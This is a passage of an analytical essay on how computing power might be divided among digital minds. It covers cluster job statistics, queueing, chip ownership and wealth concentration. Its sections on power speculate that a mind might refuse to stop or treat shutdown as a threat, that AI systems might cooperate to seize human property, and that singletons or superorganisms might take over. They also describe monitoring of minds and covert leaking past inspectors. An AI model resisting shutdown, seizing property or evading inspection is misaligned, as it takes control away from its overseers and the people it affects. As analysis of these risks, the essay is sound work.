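The exponent isn't evidence for the random-growth theory either, because similar distributions can have quite different causes. In that theory, holdings grow by reinvestment over many years. A job earns nothing it could spend on more hardware, and most jobs end within the month.

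### A month's total and a single moment

Reiss and colleagues (2012) studied the 2011 record and concluded that Google's jobs did not follow a power law. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that the earlier study measured each job's use at a given moment, whereas they added up its use over time; the two measures can differ enormously.

Suppose every job uses exactly one machine. Of every hundred jobs, 99 run for ten seconds and one runs for 30 days. The longest 1% of jobs then use 99.96% of the machine time, but the jobs running at any moment have equal shares because each has one machine.

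This example exaggerates, because Google's jobs differ in size as well as duration. Still, part of the 99.2% must reflect that some jobs run for weeks and others for moments. The choice of measure would matter a great deal for digital minds, because Shulman's one-hour copies would look like tiny jobs in a monthly total even if each had as much hardware as anybody else while it ran. A contest for hardware depends more on what each party controls at the time, and the Google study is less informative about that.

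### Waiting behind large jobs

Very unequal jobs cause trouble for small ones when they share a machine. Tirmazi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. It describes a single machine that handles jobs one at a time in order of arrival, with arrivals at random. If the machine is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time and *C*² is the squared coefficient of variation, the average wait, measured in average job lengths, is

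*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (*C*² + 1)/2.

At half load, *ρ* is 0.5 and the first factor is 1. If job lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which a job's chance of ending in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has run, *C*² is 1 and the average wait equals the average job length. With Google's *C*² of 23,312, the wait is about 11,700 times the average job length of 1.19 hours, or about 19 months. Even if the machine were idle 90% of the time, the wait would be about 1,300 times the average job length.

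The waits are so long because very long jobs take up most of the busy time, so a job that arrives when the machine is busy will probably have to wait for one of them. In a smaller example, 99 of every hundred jobs take one minute and one takes 901 minutes, so the average job takes ten minutes. If the machine is busy half the time, the formula gives an average wait of 406 minutes, so a one-minute job takes nearly seven hours on average from arrival to completion.

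If the operator reserves a tenth of the machine for short jobs and leaves the rest to long ones, a short job runs ten times more slowly. But it waits only five minutes on average and finishes 15 minutes after it arrives. The long jobs also wait for one another and run slightly more slowly, so they take about 25 hours rather than 22.

| | One shared queue | A tenth reserved for short jobs |
|---|---|---|
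| Short job, arrival to completion | 407 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Long job, arrival to completion | 1,307 minutes | 1,503 minutes |

Short jobs improve 27-fold, while long ones are delayed by 15%. Operators can also protect small jobs by giving them priority or by using fair-share scheduling, which guarantees each user a portion of the machine.

A real cluster is much more complicated than one machine with one queue. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that a data centre has many servers and that one job may occupy many of them at once. A small job can often start on a free machine while a large one runs elsewhere, and the scheduler can interrupt low-priority work. The 19-month figure therefore describes what would happen without such measures and is not a forecast. With them, delays can be very short. On a recent Alibaba cluster, half of all jobs started within a second of submission.

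### AI clusters since 2024

The Google data are more than seven years old and mostly predate large language models. Newer records from AI clusters measure time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. They show the same broad pattern, though none has a figure directly comparable to the 99.2%.

The Alibaba cluster is the largest of these cases. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 million jobs from 81 company departments on 155,410 GPUs over six months of 2025. Jobs requested a median of two GPUs and an average of 11. The largest generative AI job used over 2,000 GPUs at once and more than 800,000 GPU-hours in total.

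At its peak, the largest job held only about 1.3% of the GPUs. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, a separate analysis of the same record, Li (2026) counts about 252 million GPU-hours in the final 75 days alone. Even if the largest job had run entirely within those days, it would have used only about 0.3% of those GPU-hours. Li warns that another operator's cluster could look quite different, and this one leaves out the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products depend. Companies usually train these on separate, dedicated clusters.

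On clusters for training language models, large jobs take a much bigger share. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) covers an 800-GPU cluster in Japan while a single project used it to develop medical language models. Jobs on one eight-GPU server made up 76.9% of all jobs but used 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of all jobs and used 73.3% of the GPU time. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) covers a dedicated training cluster shared by several teams. About half of the time used for all language-model training went to 3,079 jobs that ran on at least 128 GPUs each. The true share may be higher, because the study discarded some of these large jobs for unusable records.

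All these figures measure how long jobs held GPUs, which can be very different from how much computing they did. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that 52.7% of the execution records examined from the Alibaba cluster never became ready to run, although the machine had enough GPUs for the request. The gap between holding GPUs and using them also varies between jobs. In the Japanese project, the median job on 17 to 32 servers kept its GPUs 98.4% busy, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one server, so counting actual computation would make the large jobs' share there even greater.

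### Training, serving and running agents

Training a model tends to need one large, tightly connected job, whereas answering users can run as many smaller ones. The mix therefore affects how concentrated a cluster looks. On the Alibaba cluster, serving live requests made up 54.6% of the workload, training 19.5%, and other uses of trained models, such as evaluation and data generation, 21.6%. Li and colleagues do not state whether these are shares of jobs or of GPU time. Recommendation systems and other older kinds of model, which have little to do with anything like a mind, still take about 70% of the GPU time for live requests.

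When the company's departments serve language models, they mostly choose small ones. In one month, Qwen models with up to 30 billion parameters used 60.9% of the GPU time that departments spent serving that model family, while those with more than 100 billion used 4.1%. Small models cost less and, after further training for a particular task, perform well enough. This is modest evidence that extra size adds little in routine work. It doesn't cover research or management, where Hanson expects the fastest minds.

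Some training now consists largely of running models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for one developer. The first stage of training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, four times as much as the largest job at Alibaba. In the second stage, which used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks, copies of the model attempted tasks and the developer adjusted the model according to how well they did. For every GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs were running copies of it.

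The copies made more than 100 million attempts in those four weeks. If an average attempt lasted ten minutes, about 25,000 were in progress at any moment, and if it lasted an hour, about 150,000. The developer doesn't give the duration, so these numbers only indicate a range. A published count from a different laboratory, OpenAI, is somewhat lower. About ten thousand of its agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, as described earlier, but that count covers only that project.

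Neither case shows how computing power would divide among independent minds, because in both, one company decided how many copies to run and what they should do. A scheduler might list all 25,000 attempts as one job, 25,000 jobs or anything in between, depending on how the company's engineers packaged them.

### Jobs, owners and users

The choice of unit can completely change how concentrated computer use appears. The Herfindahl index for Google's machines is about 0.001 if each job counts as a separate holder, and 1 if Google counts as the only holder. Counting by user or department gives a value in between. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days on a university cluster with 150 users. Chemists reserved 38.2% of the GPU time, chemical and biological engineers 22.7%, and ten other departments most of the rest. The index for departments is 0.22, about the same as if four or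 five departments had equal shares. At Alibaba, each department has a quota that it cannot exceed, so the division among departments depends partly on managers' decisions.

These records suggest that when many processes share hardware, a small fraction of them can use nearly all of it just because their work differs, without any of them trying to. This makes a very unequal division among digital minds more plausible, but it doesn't show that competition among them would produce one.

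In a cluster, a job's owner chooses its size and when it ends. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of the GPU time in the Japanese project, mostly because researchers set training to run longer than necessary and stopped it once the model no longer improved. A digital mind that owned property could make these choices for itself, and might buy more hardware than its work required or refuse to stop.

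Today's schedulers also rely on jobs having no interests. Google promises its jobs more processor time and memory than its machines have, because most jobs use less than they request. Minds that wanted to think faster might use everything they were promised, and the operator could then no longer promise more than it had. Alibaba lends idle GPUs to cheaper, low-priority jobs and gives them at most 60 seconds to shut down when a more important job needs the hardware. Lending the GPUs raised the proportion in use by jobs from 68% to 93%. A digital mind might regard being shut down at a minute's notice as a threat to its life, whereas a program loses at most some unsaved work.

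Finally, a job does not always correspond to one beneficiary or even one computation. A service that answers millions of people can appear as one enormous job. Some programs submit their parts to Borg separately, so a single large calculation can appear as thousands of small jobs. If a company replaced one assistant that served a million customers with a million personal assistants, each in its own job, the measured concentration would fall sharply, even though the company would still own the hardware and could still switch off every assistant.

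## How a share of computing power becomes power over others

A mind could hold most of the world's compute without having power over anyone. If it rented machines in ordinary data centres, worked on mathematics and obeyed the law, others would notice little except higher hardware prices. A technician with the administrator's password to one data centre could switch off every mind inside, even though the technician might own no compute.

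The extreme case of power over others is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A large holder of compute could move towards that position by controlling the machines other minds run on, thinking faster than they do, filling an army or police force with copies, or setting the price of compute.

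### Control of the machines

A digital mind is a program, so whoever runs its computer (the host) can pause it, copy it, read its memory or change it. A host could freeze a mind while its rivals acted, or question a private copy to learn what the original would accept in a negotiation. The host also supplies everything the mind sees and hears, so it could test the mind's loyalty in simulations without its consent. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time, and thinks that suspecting they might be in one would make them especially loyal in unusual situations.

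Hanson thinks most emulations would fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. He also points out that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. This gives emulations some protection from hosts that want money, but it wouldn't deter a host that wants secrets or obedience.

An operator needs only a small share of the world's computing hardware to have power over the minds it hosts. With a thousandth of it, the operator has complete power over the minds running there, but no such power over minds hosted elsewhere. To control most minds this way, one party would have to host most of them, though it wouldn't have to own the machines.

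Minds that could move freely between hosts would be much safer, but moving is slow, and the old host could cut the connection at any point. On the rough estimate given earlier, a human emulation takes up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Sending that at 100 gigabits per second takes 29 to 58 hours, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as three to seven years.

Backups with several hosts protect against deletion but make theft easier. Suppose a mind leaves a copy with each of five hosts, and each host independently has a 10% chance of turning against it. There is a one in 100,000 chance that all five do and no copy survives, but a 41% chance that at least one does and has a copy to abuse. Cryptographers can reduce the second risk by splitting the stored file into five pieces, so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing. It then takes three bad hosts to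 abuse or destroy the mind, and the chance of having that many is about 0.9%. This works only for a mind in storage, because a mind running in the ordinary way has to be whole and readable somewhere.

Encrypted computation could partly protect a digital mind from its host. In principle, a host can run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, so it could run a mind without being able to read its thoughts or plant a chosen belief. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography may hinder singletons that rely on strong central control. But present methods are typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, and emulations whose wages only cover their hardware could not pay for the extra computing. Encryption also would not stop a host from switching the mind off.

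All of this assumes that the legal owners of hardware control what runs on it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that much of the risk from emulation depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. A group that owned 1% of all hardware but could break into half of the rest would have more power than any honest owner, though ownership figures would not show it.

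### More time to think

A faster mind gets more thinking time before every decision it shares with others. Suppose several parties have 24 hours to answer a proposed treaty. In the table, each speed is about eight times the one below it, as Hanson expects, and the hardware price is the invented $10,000 a year from the earlier wage example. The table assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed.

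| Speed-up | Thinking time before the deadline | Cost of hardware for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | $27 |
| 125 | 125 days | $3,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 days (2.7 years) | $27,000 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 days (22 years) | $219,000 |

The party with 1,000 days could study the history of every clause and rehearse its answers to every likely objection, while the one at human speed would barely have time to read the document twice. Speed could give the same advantage inside an organisation. A single very fast emulation might fill the top thousand management posts of a large firm, raise its subordinates to its own speed for meetings, and insist on inspecting their emotions while they talked. Hanson gives leaders' greater speed as one reason he thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among emulations than among humans.

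A mind needs only a tiny share of the computing power to gain this advantage. A thousand machines, less than 0.003% of the 36 million in the example, are enough to run one mind at 1,000 times human speed, so slower parties can often match it. An emulation on subsistence wages can't spare $27,000 for a fast delegate, but 10,000 of them could hire one for $2.70 each. They could also refuse to decide within a day. The fast mind gains most when a decision can't be delayed, as in a battle or a financial panic, and when the slower parties are too disorganised to hire a delegate.

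Thinking time is also worth less without new information, and most information from the physical world arrives at its usual pace. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes someone who thinks at 10,000 times human speed watching a friend drop a teacup. A one-metre fall would last about 75 subjective minutes, but the observer still couldn't catch the cup with an arm that needs half a second to reach it. Hanson points out that small limbs move and respond faster than large ones, so the natural body for a mind at 1,000 times human speed is about a millimetre tall. Such a mind might control a swarm of tiny machines very well but gain much less from its speed when driving a tank.

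Human institutions would have the most difficulty keeping up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is about AI rapidly accelerating progress, warns that there would be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. If the economy doubled every month, a law that took six months to pass would take effect in an economy 64 times the size of the one its drafters had studied.

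### Copies as soldiers, police and inspectors

A human ruler needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse an order. Shulman suggests that emulations could remove this limit. A government could start billions of copies of one saved emulation whose loyalties it had tested, and staff its army, bureaucracy and police force with these like-minded copies. Replacing them often with fresh copies would keep their opinions from drifting. Shulman thinks there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. He expects a government could use this force to keep people from developing weapons of mass destruction, to uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

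If everyone ran at the same speed, assigning one watcher to each resident would take half of all the compute in use. If each watcher instead checked a hundred residents in turn, the watchers would take about 1%, so a government could supervise a population fairly closely without holding much compute. But it would need access to the machines the residents ran on, and robots or weapons to act outside them. Robots and weapons take time to build, no matter how fast the minds that operate them can multiply.

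Uniformity is also a weakness. Anyone who stole the saved state could try bribes, arguments and tricks on private copies until something worked, then use it on every guard in the country. A guard newly started from the saved state wouldn't know about an attempt made yesterday unless colleagues had kept good records. A government could protect itself by recruiting from several clans, but it would then have to persuade several kinds of mind, instead of one, to obey an order to attack the public.

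Shulman also argues that superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion for a common aim, would fear war less. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants were self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost copies as it built new hardware with the spoils of war, and its members would regard the losses as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. If its economy doubled every month, it would regain its former size in a little over three months.

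That argument works best with only two powers. If there are three equal powers and one destroys another, the attacker keeps a tenth of its strength and the bystander keeps all of it. The attacker's share of what remains falls from a third to 9%, and if both survivors then grow equally fast, it never recovers its position. The attacker's members may be indifferent to deletion, but the group still needs hardware to pursue its aims. Hanson similarly expects emulations to fear war's destruction even if they need not fear death. A superorganism would therefore be most dangerous when it had a single serious rival, or when it could strike without much retaliation.

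The same techniques might help keep the peace. Two states often can't agree to limit dangerous technology because neither trusts the other to comply, and inspectors who could find a hidden laboratory could also steal military secrets. In Shulman's proposal, two states governed by different superorganisms would form joint inspection teams with copies from both. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. They would observe and test every citizen for violations, and each member would have its own way to raise the alarm. All their messages would be public and too short to contain hidden codes. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so they would forget whatever else they had seen.

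Hanson describes a similar device, a "safe" from which two short-lived copies can send out only one bit, a yes or no. If an inspector sent one such answer a day, leaking a one-megabyte weapon design would take about 22,000 years. A thousand inspectors working together could leak it in 22 years. But some secrets are much shorter. A single answer could reveal whether a missile site was occupied.

The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to supply the computers the inspectors run on. Publishing a program's code lets both sides check it, but doesn't prove that a particular machine is running that code, or that the pictures it receives are real. A cheating state could show the team a simulated country. Both sides would need to trust the hardware and the cameras, and to be confident that neither had a large undeclared data centre. Shulman's teams could make an inspection agreement much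 cheaper and more thorough, but somebody would still have to check the machines.

### Setting the price of compute

A large owner could also put pressure on others without interfering with anybody's mind, by taking machines off the market to raise the rent. In the earlier example, 36 million emulations each pay $10,000 a year for hardware, which is what it costs to supply. Suppose one party owns part of that hardware, small owners rent out all of the rest, and nobody can build more. If taking a machine out of service saves its yearly cost, the large owner makes the most profit by leaving some of its machines idle.

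| Large owner's share of hardware | Yearly rent | Emulations running | Emulations priced out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | $10,000 | 36 million | none |
| One third | $11,000 | 29.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Half | $11,800 | 25.9 million | 10.1 million |
| 90% | $15,900 | 14.2 million | 21.8 million |
| All | $20,000 | 9 million | 27 million |

Hardware rent rises only 10% if the large owner has a third of the hardware, and approaches double only when that owner is close to a monopoly. But at subsistence wages, even a 10% rise leaves 6.4 million emulations without machines. The survivors earn more but pay all of the extra income to hardware owners.

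Withdrawing machines to raise rents requires more concentration than the other ways to gain power over other minds, and it is the easiest for competitors to undo. Any rent above $10,000 makes it profitable to build more machines. If the small owners have half the hardware and can double it in a month, they would need about three weeks to replace everything the large owner has withdrawn. To keep its advantage, the large owner would have to control something they can't produce themselves, such as a chip design.

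Refusing individual customers might be a more effective use of market power than raising prices for everyone. An owner with 90% of the hardware could turn away one troublesome clan at almost no cost to itself, and the clan would have to bid for space on the remaining 10%. If there were many independent suppliers, one would probably take the clan's money. The threat of refusal is credible only if the other suppliers have no spare capacity, fear the large owner, or depend on it for their own chips.

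### One authority or many competitors

Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form than people might otherwise expect. One superorganism could conquer its rivals, or several could extend their joint inspection teams until they covered the world. He thinks emulations would probably try to create a singleton if they could, because the alternative is frightening. Without one, a small edge in productivity can decide which groups survive, so every group is under pressure to experiment on its own minds. If a change raises output at some risk of insanity or altered values, competitors may have to adopt it too. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

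Bostrom argues that a singleton could also end arms races, and that one established in advance might share the benefits of a new technology more equally than whoever won the race for it. He considers a singleton more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. He also sees a major drawback. Because a singleton has no neighbours, a bad one could not lose its people to them, learn from them or fall to them, as a badly governed state may.

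In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that organisations might grow somewhat, but not to the size of a civilisation. He thinks competition could stay robust even if the largest clan held about a third of the total. In *The Age of Em*, he expects most emulations to live in a few big city-states, each of which might have a strong ruler, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of cities and firms. He accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

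A limit of one third is more reassuring about markets than about force. Under the ranking rule used earlier, if the tail exponent is 0.7, the three largest clans hold about 34%, 13% and 7% of computing power, so an alliance of the three would have more than everybody else combined. Hanson's shifting coalitions are a reason to doubt that such an alliance would last, since each member would have to worry that the other two might take its third of the spoils. But it might last if the members used Shulman's inspection teams to verify one another's promises.

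An analogy with evolution favours Hanson. No organism has displaced all the others, partly because success changes the environment. A predator that becomes very common runs short of prey, and the prey that survive are those best able to escape it. Anyone who found a way to exploit the particular weaknesses of a dominant group of minds would likewise benefit. The analogy fails if some general ability, such as intelligence, gives an advantage against every opponent. A sufficiently capable mind could then copy any rival's strategy or create a specialist to carry it out. But it still couldn't copy advantages that depend on position, such as holding an office or owning a site.

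Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also appeal to evolution and call the traditional picture of AI as a single, titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". But a singleton need not be a single mind. On Bostrom's definition, a democratic world republic would count, and so would a moral code if nearly everyone followed it and its followers could enforce it. A singleton could also contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

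This removes part of the disagreement, because a few hundred clans could compete fiercely for customers under a treaty that none of them could break. Hanson would then be right about the market and Shulman about the government. They still disagree about whether anybody could enforce such a treaty everywhere. That depends less on how compute is divided than on whether inspectors can find hidden machines and trust the machines they themselves run on. If they can, a singleton could form even if no clan held more than a few percent of the compute, while if they can't, many powers could survive even with very unequal shares.

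A participant in an online discussion of Hanson's reply thought both authors had overlooked the obvious remedy, a competition authority that blocks mergers and breaks up any group that grows too large. The participant argued that a unified system would be unlikely to arise as long as people kept choosing fragmentation. The response was that such an authority would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it would have to be able to overcome any local challenge to it.

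The response is correct that a worldwide commission would be a singleton. National competition authorities can break up a company because the state behind them is stronger than the company. A commission able to break up the largest superorganism on Earth would likewise have to be stronger than that superorganism, and able to stop anyone from building a rival to the commission itself. But it wouldn't have to be a tyrant. It might do nothing except cap the size of clans, and its subjects could be much freer than under a superorganism that had won a war.

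Fragmentation could also survive without a singleton if several states each limited the size of groups within their borders, or if smaller powers allied against any power that was becoming too strong and then disbanded. Both arrangements are fragile when economies double every few weeks. A state that kept its own groups small could soon fall behind one that didn't, and an alliance that took half a year to assemble might find that its opponent had grown dozens of times larger.

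## Which present owners and institutions would carry over

A society of digital minds would start out unequal, because somebody would already own the chips, the power stations and the shares in the companies that run them, and governments would already make the rules. Some of these owners and governments might keep their position, but others might lose it within months.

### Who owns AI computing capacity now

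The research organisation Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, sales figures and analysts' reports. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the five companies' share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. If the other four split their combined 46% equally, the Herfindahl index of concentration would be about 0.12, the same as for eight or nine equal owners.

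Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, but their share depends on the measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% when it counts chips by the electricity they draw, presumably because Chinese companies own less efficient chips. Clusters located in China had 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, and those in the United States had about three-quarters, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nearly all owners depend on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

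Some of the companies that use the most compute rent most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, and Anthropic 1.2 million, although the uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, including Google. The five leading AI developers together used about a third of the world's AI compute.

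If human emulation arrived on today's hardware, very few organisations could host it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so on the rough estimate given earlier, one human emulation would fill 16,000 to 33,000 of them. Google's entire stock would hold between 150 and 310 emulations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) counts arithmetic instead of memory and gets a far higher figure for the whole world in 2024, between a hundred thousand and ten million brain-equivalents.

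Today's chips won't carry over, because emulation is probably decades away and hardware ages fast. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30% of their value each year, which leaves less than 3% after ten years. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an owner with a quarter of the total who stopped buying chips would have under 8% after one year and about 2% after two, even if no chip wore out.

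Today's owners therefore have to keep spending to hold their position. They can afford to, for now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects over $1 trillion for 2027. A company's income, its sites and its place in the queue for chips could last into an age of digital minds.

### Why inequality might harden

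The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can replace workers. Until now, tools have needed people to use them, so as the rich bought more tools, each extra tool earned less and each worker became more valuable. This limited the concentration of wealth. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this account, at least for the United States. Robots that can run other robots would remove that limit, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned them.

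Income would then become as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. The highest income Gini coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

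The type of property matters too. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Without wages, people who have no capital would also lose their main way of acquiring it. Suppose an heir owns $1 million, earns 5% a year and spends all the income. A worker who starts with nothing and saves $20,000 of wages a year at the same return will overtake the heir after about 26 years. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up for a similar reason. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because they had plenty of underused labour and could import equipment for it to use. Once labour adds little to output, countries' incomes would stay roughly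 in proportion to the capital they started with.

The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI would make it easier to turn money into results. Rich people often fail to do this today because outstanding workers are rare, hard to recognise and attached to their own projects. An AI system that turned out to be an outstanding researcher could be copied for everyone who could pay for the hardware, and investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without finding a single human founder. Rudolf expects that unknown people will no longer be able to gain influence through science, business or the world of ideas. Politics would perhaps be the least affected, because voters may still want human politicians.

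This would differ somewhat for emulations. An employer could legally copy an outstanding person only if it owned the right to do so, which was worth $90 billion a year in the earlier wage example. A brilliant person with no savings might become enormously rich by keeping that right. But they would need someone to pay for the scan, and an investor would probably demand all or most of the right in return. The terms agreed before scanning could affect a clan's wealth more than anything its members did afterwards.

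### What the critics dispute

Albrecht (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always cover what it loses in value plus the 3–5% a year that savers want in exchange for delaying their spending. Equipment that loses 5–10% of its value a year therefore has to return 8–15%, while chips that lose 30% have to return 33–35%. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete, so accumulation might stop with capital's share at 60%, 70% or 80%.

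That is a good objection to the claim about the endpoint, but emulations would weaken it. Each machine that runs an emulation adds a worker, so adding hardware never leads to a shortage of workers. While the number of emulations kept growing, human wages for mental work couldn't stay far above the cost of running one, which was $10,000 a year in the earlier example. If land or energy then became scarce, landowners and energy companies would gain, but workers wouldn't.

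Customers who insist on a human would be an exception. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that people will go on wanting art, conversation and love from other people, and will create new jobs to provide them, just as they created other jobs when the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later. Such jobs would still allow people to save. How much they could save is unclear, because most of the income would have to come from customers with capital, and some customers might accept an emulated person as human enough.

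Other critics doubt that human property would survive. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners and that courts uphold property claims of any size. He argues that if AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly all of it, and that if they couldn't, they would have trouble trading. He also thinks that AI systems might cooperate to seize human property while respecting one another's, as powerful groups have often done to rich groups that lacked power.

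Zvi's criticism applies to human owners of compute, who would need digital minds to manage it. At some point their ownership might be little more than a record that the managers chose to honour. Emulations of present owners might solve this problem, since they would have the originals' memories and perhaps a claim to their estates. But a law that let an emulation inherit would also have to specify which of its copies inherited.

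There is some historical evidence for expecting upheaval. Readers of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* pointed out that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists all lost positions that had seemed permanent. One asked why rich incumbents would start beating newcomers when they don't reliably do so now, citing Google, which invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and still fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures on compute are even stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, though it owned almost none of them.

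However, OpenAI could raise money and rent chips because it had people whom investors couldn't easily find elsewhere, and Rudolf expects that advantage to disappear. A newcomer without scarce talent would have to attract investors with something else, such as a better site or a secret.

### Would states keep their authority?

Rudolf thinks modern states treat their citizens well partly because they need educated workers, prosperous customers and willing soldiers. Citizens also have leverage, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fight. A state whose economy and army ran on machines would lose these reasons to treat its citizens well. Only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, so most people would have no strong tradition of equal rights to replace that leverage.

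Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power through what they can destroy as well as what they produce, and that a society could deliberately keep this destructive power widely spread. One critic replied that biological weapons, which they mention, threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on computers, and that a government has a motive to shrink a population that can blackmail it. The reply seems right about digital minds, since a pathogen can't infect a data centre, though it could kill the humans who still maintain one.

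States might also keep their borders but lose control of what happens within them. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its taxes, and all new investment then goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a return of 5% a year, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take one year. If a government taxed compute heavily, most of the compute could soon be elsewhere, unless other governments did the same.

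### Unequal access to AI agents

A similar inequality may already be developing among people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) divide it into three parts: whether someone can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many agents they can run. Quality includes reasoning, speed and reliability, as well as access to databases and other tools, which an agent needs in order to act rather than only advise.

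They see two differences from earlier gaps in access to technology. A person with a thousand agents is closer to an employer with a thousand staff than to someone with a better computer. Agents also compete directly, so a customer's cheap agent may have to negotiate with a company's expensive one. The customer could then do worse even if the cheap agent improved, because the company's agent could improve faster.

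Good basic agents could still narrow existing gaps by filling in forms, claiming benefits or comparing prices for people who could never afford an adviser. Sharp and colleagues think access to basic agents will probably be wide, but the most valuable uses will remain unequal. Their argument is mostly a framework, with little direct evidence yet on how agents affect who gets what. It does show that control of payment systems and key databases is worth watching as well as ownership of chips, because a company with that control can decide which agents are useful.

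### Do early adopters keep their lead?

Hanson has compared the major transitions from other primates to human foragers, then to farming, then to industry. Those who moved first gained each time, but their gains seem to have shrunk. Early humans replaced their closest relatives, while the British, who industrialised first, didn't replace anybody on that scale.

He gives three reasons. Economies now double in fewer generations, so the pioneers' descendants have less time to outbreed everyone else before others adopt the new methods. People have become better at sharing information, so an idea can spread without the people who first had it. Modern competitors also depend on one another for trade, which makes them harder to displace than rivals who live independently.

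The first reason would reverse for emulations, whose generations could be very short. Sending a human emulation over a fast link would take 29 to 58 hours, as calculated earlier, so 12 to 25 rounds of copying would fit into a month. If the economy doubled every month, a lineage could replace its rivals well within one doubling, provided it could get their hardware. The second reason holds for published methods but not for a skill that exists only in one clan's private files. Trade would still protect clans that were good at different things, but it would protect humans less, because an economy of emulations might hardly need them.

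How much a pioneer gains depends on how many times its productive capacity doubles before others adopt the same technology. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's capacity and keeps doubling it while everyone else's stays constant. Once the others adopt the technology, they grow equally fast, so shares stop changing.

| Lead, in doublings | Pioneer's lasting share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
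| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 98% |

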